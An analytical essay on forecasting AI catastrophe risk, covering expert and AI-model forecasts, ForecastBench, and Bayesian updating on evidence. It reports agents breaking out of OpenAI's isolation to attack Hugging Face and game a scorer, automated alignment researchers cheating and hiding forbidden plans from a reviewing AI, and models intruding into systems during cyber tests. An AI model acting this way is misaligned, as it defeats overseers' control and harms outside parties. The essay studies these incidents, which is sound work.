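
The panel is a recurring Forecasting Research Institute survey of several hundred experts, dozens of superforecasters and a sample of the public. Its members include computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The first row of the table shows the experts' answers when the question assumed neither scenario.

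| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% for 2100 is less than half of what the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave, but it comes from different people in a wider range of fields, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried.

The panel expects smaller disasters much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% probability to AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also meet this lower threshold, and the median expert gave a 2% probability to one by 2050. Taken together, these two medians imply that if an event meeting the lower threshold happens by 2050, the chance of a catastrophe by then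 is about 1 in 30.

An overall estimate requires the probability of each of the two scenarios. An earlier round of the panel asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, with the rest going to a scenario in between. The Institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, but they are predictions of how the panel's choices would be divided.

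That is like asking what share of the vote a candidate will get. Someone who expects her to get 55% may be almost certain that she will win, so the 55% isn't the probability of her winning. Similarly, an expert could be 99% sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The 23% is a prediction about other people's opinions, and we can't recover the experts' own probabilities from it. After readers pointed this out, the Institute corrected the wording of its report.

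We can at least work out what weight would make the table consistent. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and r was the probability of the rapid one, the figures for 2050 would require:

(1 − r) × 1% + r × 5% = 2%

This gives r = 25%, while the figures for 2100 give 38%, so the answers aren't exactly consistent. Medians don't have to be consistent with each other, and this calculation also ignores the scenario in between.

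Forecasters have a poor record on AI, and the table helps show how much their estimates of risk would grow if they corrected for it. An expert who agreed with every median in the table and then became certain of rapid progress would raise her estimate for 2050 from 2% to 5%, and for 2100 from 5% to 10%. These are substantial increases, but her estimates would still be far below those of anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely. To raise them further, she would also have to decide that rapid progress is more likely to lead to catastrophe than she had thought.

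In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the Institute told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median rose to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The figures before and after are only roughly comparable because the second question asked about human extinction without naming a cause.

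The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress in 2050 also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would divide the risk by five. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to explain why. A bad economy can help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so a forecaster could correctly say that the economy will probably be worse if the opposition wins, without believing that the opposition would damage it. Likewise, rapid AI progress might be more probable where companies are reckless and governments weak, conditions that would be dangerous for other reasons. However, the panel's optimists and pessimists did agree on a causal explanation, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

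### Asking the AI models

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

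The first forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

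These are higher than the human panel's 0.3%, 2% and 5%, and the gap widens with time. The models' forecasts also imply that the annual risk grows quickly. Subtracting the first year's 0.01% from the 0.47% leaves an average of about 0.14% a year over the remaining three and a third years, some 14 times the first year's risk. Faster progress raises the forecasts too. Each model's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI capabilities six months later would be at the high end of that model's predictions.

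The range from 1.5% to 7.5% is a poor measure of how uncertain the risk is, because agreement between the four models is weak evidence, as it was for the 241 models that answered AI Impacts' question. The four come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and can search the same web, where they may find the human panel's forecasts and well-known people's P(doom) estimates.

The sources that AI forecasters find may also be wrong. In its launch post, the Institute writes that Dario Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he gave neither a clear outcome nor a date for his 25%. A model that read the post could repeat the mistake and count his figure as an expert opinion about extinction.

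The dashboard does have one clear advantage over a panel, which is that models don't get tired. The Institute can ask them hundreds of questions every week in the same words and see how the answers change after an event. Even if the 6% is badly wrong, a sudden rise to 12% might be informative. But the Institute always uses the four highest-scoring models, so we would have to make sure that the rise wasn't due to a new model joining them.

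### What parity on ForecastBench means

The Forecasting Research Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because of ForecastBench, its test of how well AI predicts real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up.

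Half of the test favours computers. Its "dataset questions" are about figures such as share prices and interest rates, for which a forecaster mostly has to look up past values. The "market questions" come from platforms where people forecast or bet on events, and the Institute considers them a better test of judgement. A system by Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on these market questions.

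If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a difference like the one the Institute observed about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's entry, the figure was 14%. These results are compatible with the AI systems being as skilled as the superforecasters, somewhat better or somewhat worse.

The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI systems it compares them with answered different questions later, so the Institute has to extrapolate, a weakness it acknowledges. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that its forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the complaint is fair. *Not So Fast* also notes that some market questions, such as whether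 Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, don't require much geopolitical insight.

Copying market prices may be a bigger problem. Systems can see the current price when they answer a market question, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price. After Dominus allowed for the luck expected among so many forecasters, none reliably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close.

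If two forecasters can both see good market prices and get nearly the same score, we learn that neither made the market's forecasts much worse, but not which of them could have forecast well without the prices. Forecasters have no dependable price to copy for a catastrophe in 2050, because nobody can expect to collect on the bet.

Another risk is leakage, where a system finds the answer in a text written after the event it is supposed to predict. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of comparisons between AI and human forecasters, concludes that leakage or statistical noise could still explain AI systems' apparent parity with superforecasters. Leakage can't affect a forecast about 2050, but leakage in past tests could make us trust the forecaster too much.

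If the best AI systems do match superforecasters on ForecastBench, and both groups' skill carries over equally well to long-term risks, we should trust an AI's estimate of catastrophe about as much as a superforecaster's. But the superforecasters' accuracy on short-term questions wasn't linked to any particular view of the long-term risk. The dashboard also uses four general models, and Alexander thinks such models are about six months behind the specialised systems at the top of ForecastBench.

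He also says that AI forecasters are weak on conditional questions, such as how dangerous the world would be with faster progress or stricter rules. This matters more for AI risk than for most subjects, because these are the questions a government would most like to ask. When the Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he talked to think they are still worse at them than the best humans.

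The other weakness is that AI may be unusually hard to forecast. Some experts deny that it is a special case, but Alexander thinks the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In his latest example, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, by the end of the year.

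## What evidence should change the estimate

Nobody can directly test whether superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe without building it, and by then it might be too late to use the result. But most theories about superintelligent AI also have consequences for weaker systems, and we can already look for some of these. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't fully determine an AI's goals. If they're right, today's systems should sometimes pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can catch dangerous behaviour early, in which case we should see small failures before large ones, and see companies learn from them.

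A successful prediction supports a theory only if rival theories made the same observation less probable. Suppose someone puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 5%. They think a certain observation has a 60% probability if such a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so by Bayes's theorem their odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, and their estimate rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If the two probabilities had been 95% and 90%, the ratio would have been about 1.06 and their estimate would have risen only to 5.3%.

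He also has to update if the observation doesn't occur. The ratio is then 40% / 80%, or 0.5, and his credence falls to 2.6%. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. That violates Bayes's theorem, because if seeing something would make you more worried, not seeing it has to make you less worried, at least slightly.

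### How far today's systems are a guide

Even a clear observation of today's systems may tell us little about superintelligent ones. Let q be the chance that the two are alike in the respect that matters. If they are, the observation has probability a if a catastrophe is coming and b if it isn't. If they aren't alike, it has the same probability, m, either way. Then:

likelihood ratio = (q × a + (1 − q) × m) / (q × b + (1 − q) × m)

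In the man's example, a was 60% and b was 20%. If m is 40% and q, the chance that today's systems are a guide, is one in four, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.45 / 0.35, or about 1.3. His credence rises to 6.3% instead of 14%. People who agree about what happened in an experiment can therefore disagree about how much it matters because they have different values of q.

### What we can predict about our own opinions

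In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith asks how a person's credence should change over time. A coherent person can't expect a net change, because her credence today has to equal the weighted average of those she might have later. Suppose she is at 5% and thinks that next year's evidence will take her either to 20% or to 2%. If p is the chance of going to 20%:

p × 20% + (1 − p) × 2% = 5%

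This makes p one in six, so she should think she is five times as likely to become less worried as to become more worried.

A good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of her next update. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100%, because a 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

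The rule also limits large increases: the chance that your credence will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. If someone at 2% gave more than a 50% chance to reaching 4%, the average of her later credences would be above 2% even if all the others were zero. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate has to be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of doom. Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, can give at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 99%.

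Sceptics waiting for a particular kind of evidence can use the rule to check their estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%.

### Why each new model alarms people

When a company releases a much better model, many people become more worried about AI, even if they had expected models to improve. Carlsmith thinks they knew in the abstract what was coming but didn't feel it. When he first used one of the language models then available, it matched his stated expectations, but part of him was still surprised.

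He explains the mistake with GPT-6, which was a distant prospect in 2023. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of doom at 50% if she saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so her estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and she finds it hard to imagine her reaction, so she guesses that seeing a scary smart model would put her at 20% instead of 50%, and gets 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as she expected, her estimate jumps to 50%.

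Carlsmith made this mistake himself. He originally put the total risk at 5% and his credence in the first premise at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if someone built the dangerous kind of system. He soon realised that facing machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would.

If you expect to become more worried about AI later, and you trust that reaction, you have reason to raise your estimate now. That trust isn't always warranted. A man with a fear of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but this gives him no reason to think so today. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self about AI, because that person will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. Our reactions can also be too weak. When an AI does something that once sounded frightening, our daily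 lives still feel ordinary, so it is easy to conclude that this wasn't what we had feared.

Growing alarm is reasonable when something has surprised you, such as faster progress than you expected or the resignation of well-informed people, but it can also be reasonable when nothing has. Carlsmith gives an example that Katja Grace suggested to him. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill you. Your risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%.

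The woman with the 4.1% estimate is in a similar position. She gives superintelligent AI a 70% chance of arriving this century, so if she became certain of its arrival and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise to 4.1% / 0.7, or 5.9%. She can expect a rise of that size as AI improves. If her estimate rises to 30%, either she has learned something about the danger itself or her old estimate was wrong.

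In the second case, Carlsmith thinks the person should admit the mistake. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable shouldn't stay near 0.1% to look consistent. Frequent swings are more suspicious. A coherent reasoner whose estimate is 20% would give a probability below half a per cent to moving up to 30% and back ten times.

### Faster growth in capabilities

The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, much faster than most forecasters expected. This growth doesn't follow from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about what happens if someone builds superintelligent AI, not when. People who think uncertainty rules out a very low estimate spread their credence over many dates, so fast growth should make them move some of it to earlier ones. Among those with low estimates, Thorstad expected slower growth, so the trend somewhat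 weakens his case.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make readers more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI to affect society gradually even if its abilities advance quickly. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every benchmark that the leading companies were then using. High scores on those benchmarks therefore do little to show which side is right.

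Fast growth makes superintelligent AI more likely to arrive soon, but we learn almost nothing from it about what such a system would do. People who reject single probabilities disagree mostly about the latter. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with predicting the technology of the following years with eerie accuracy, but his predictions about its effects on society were much less accurate.

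### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

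People who think catastrophe is likely had expected something like this. A high score is the sort of goal that training might instil by accident, and access to other computers is useful for almost any goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander was baffled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander thought that anyone who had read about AI risk should have expected it. The title of a forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes the same reaction as Altman's, which is the one Carlsmith warned about.

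Narayanan and Kapoor's position did not rule this out. In the joint statement, they had agreed that AIs would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. But in their guide, they claimed that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack counts against that claim, since the agents got past OpenAI's controls and, according to a Reuters report that Alexander quotes, were "loose" for almost a week before anyone caught them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had been careless and that better controls would have worked.

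People who want to rule out very low estimates give some credence to both of these views, so the attack should have surprised them less than it did the optimists but more than the pessimists. People who reject single probabilities could have predicted that each side would interpret it differently. According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen found it reassuring that the attack did so little damage. Alexander replied that nobody should relax about a hurricane just because its first cloud brings only light rain.

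Both have a point. If a first incident had a 90% probability of being mild in a world heading for catastrophe and 99% in a safe one (invented figures), a mild first incident would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 0.91. That is evidence of safety, as Cowen thought, but it is very weak.

These agents may also be a poor guide to superintelligent AI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the attack couldn't show that such training fails. Alexander thought this was possible but only a guess. The test was also badly designed, because it could reject a working solution for not being the intended one. An AI that cheats on an unfair test might never try to take power from people. But one that did seek power might be more careful not to attract attention.

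Knowing why the agents behaved this way would help us decide how far to generalise from their behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to keep records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the motives behind them.

### Automated alignment researchers

A more hopeful result came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Teams of five copies of the model proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, compared scores and repeated this for up to two days.

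The AI researchers' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on tests they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison overstates the AI's advantage.

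People with low estimates would expect AIs to behave well in these tests, since they think developers can correct faults and use AI to help. Yudkowsky and Soares would be less reassured by good results but not very surprised, since they think good behaviour in ordinary conditions reveals little about an AI's motives. Someone undecided between the two views should become slightly less worried. Someone who rejects single probabilities would add that how much the results matter depends on whether the tests measure anything relevant to a superintelligent system, which is the point in dispute.

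Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their method works only on failures that people can already measure, and a new, dangerous failure would have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. The AIs doing the research also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score, and a few tried to disguise forbidden plans from the AI that reviewed them. None of this affected the reported methods, but more skillful cheating might have.

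One of their experiments was closer to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, because the weaker model had to train the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on a common index. Sonnet was also training Opus to do well on the same kind of simulated conversation used to calculate the final score.

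Such audits can miss serious problems. After some of its models broke into other organisations' systems during cyber tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment that severe.

### Adding up the three observations

The man with the 5% credence could quantify the three observations with numbers like these, which are invented. The last column is based on a one in four chance that today's systems are a guide, with m halfway between the two probabilities.

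| Observation | Probability if a catastrophe is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio at face value | Ratio after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in capabilities | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| The attack on Hugging Face | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.29 |
| Success of the automated researchers | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| All three | | | 3.15 | 1.3 |

Taken at face value, the three observations would raise his credence from 5% to 14%, but after the discount they would raise it only to 6.4%. Someone who thought the attack had nothing to do with superintelligent AI would barely change their credence. Whatever numbers readers put in the table, they would need a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to go from 5% to 50%.

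### Why survival so far proves little

The lack of a global AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against those who predict one, because nearly all of them expected us to be alive in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligent AI, which nobody has built, and even Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

The lack of an AI catastrophe so far should greatly lower the estimate only of someone who had expected one by now. If the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe was 99.9% if one is coming this century, and practically 100% if none is, the likelihood ratio is 0.999. Someone who started at 20% should then be at 19.98%.

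Years without a catastrophe lower the estimate more if the danger is already present. If AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity in each of the next 24 years and none after that, the total risk is about 21%. After ten safe years, it falls to 13% because fewer dangerous years remain. If the danger begins only when superintelligent AI arrives, ten safe years before then would not lower the risk in this way.

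### What would separate the positions

Observations that would settle the matter soon are surprisingly hard to find. In July 2025, people from both sides of the later joint statement spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They disagree about the decade after that. Asterisk reports that Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within ten years people are using AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can.

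This would show that they were wrong about the speed of change, but not that AI will kill us. To judge that, we need observations about control. The table lists some that we could make by 2035. Its probabilities are illustrative and already allow for the differences between the systems we would observe and superintelligent ones.

| Observation by 2035 | Probability if a catastrophe is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 5% credence becomes, if it happens | And if it doesn't |
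|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find that an AI with full alignment training hid an unwanted goal until after its release | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17% | 2.4% |
| AI agents keep running for months while their developer tries to remove them | 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% | 3.7% |
| AI automates AI research, and progress becomes ten times faster | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 12% | 3.2% |
| Weaker AI finds every hidden goal that testers plant in much stronger AI | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 7.3% |

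Finding a hidden goal in a fully trained model would answer Shlegeris's objection to drawing conclusions from the Hugging Face attack. Agents that survived attempts to remove them would be stronger evidence, because people would have noticed the problem and still failed to fix it. Whether that happens is close to the question that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worriers found most useful. Much faster research would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect obstacles outside the AI to slow research down, but its likelihood ratio is lower because a fast-improving AI could still be obedient. Success at finding planted goals would be the most reassuring result in the table, because it would test oversight across a large gap in ability, which the experiment with Sonnet and Opus didn't do.

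People who reject single probabilities will object that nobody agrees on the numbers in the middle columns. Both sides could at least write down their own numbers before the results are known, so that neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened. If they agreed on the ratios, they would know how much each result should change their estimates, even if they started with very different ones.

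The last column also depends on how good the investigators are. Suppose they would find a hidden goal only one time in three. The probabilities in the first row would then fall to 20% and 5%. A discovery would still have a ratio of 4 and raise the man's credence from 5% to 17%, but finding nothing would lower it only to 4.2%, instead of 2.4%.
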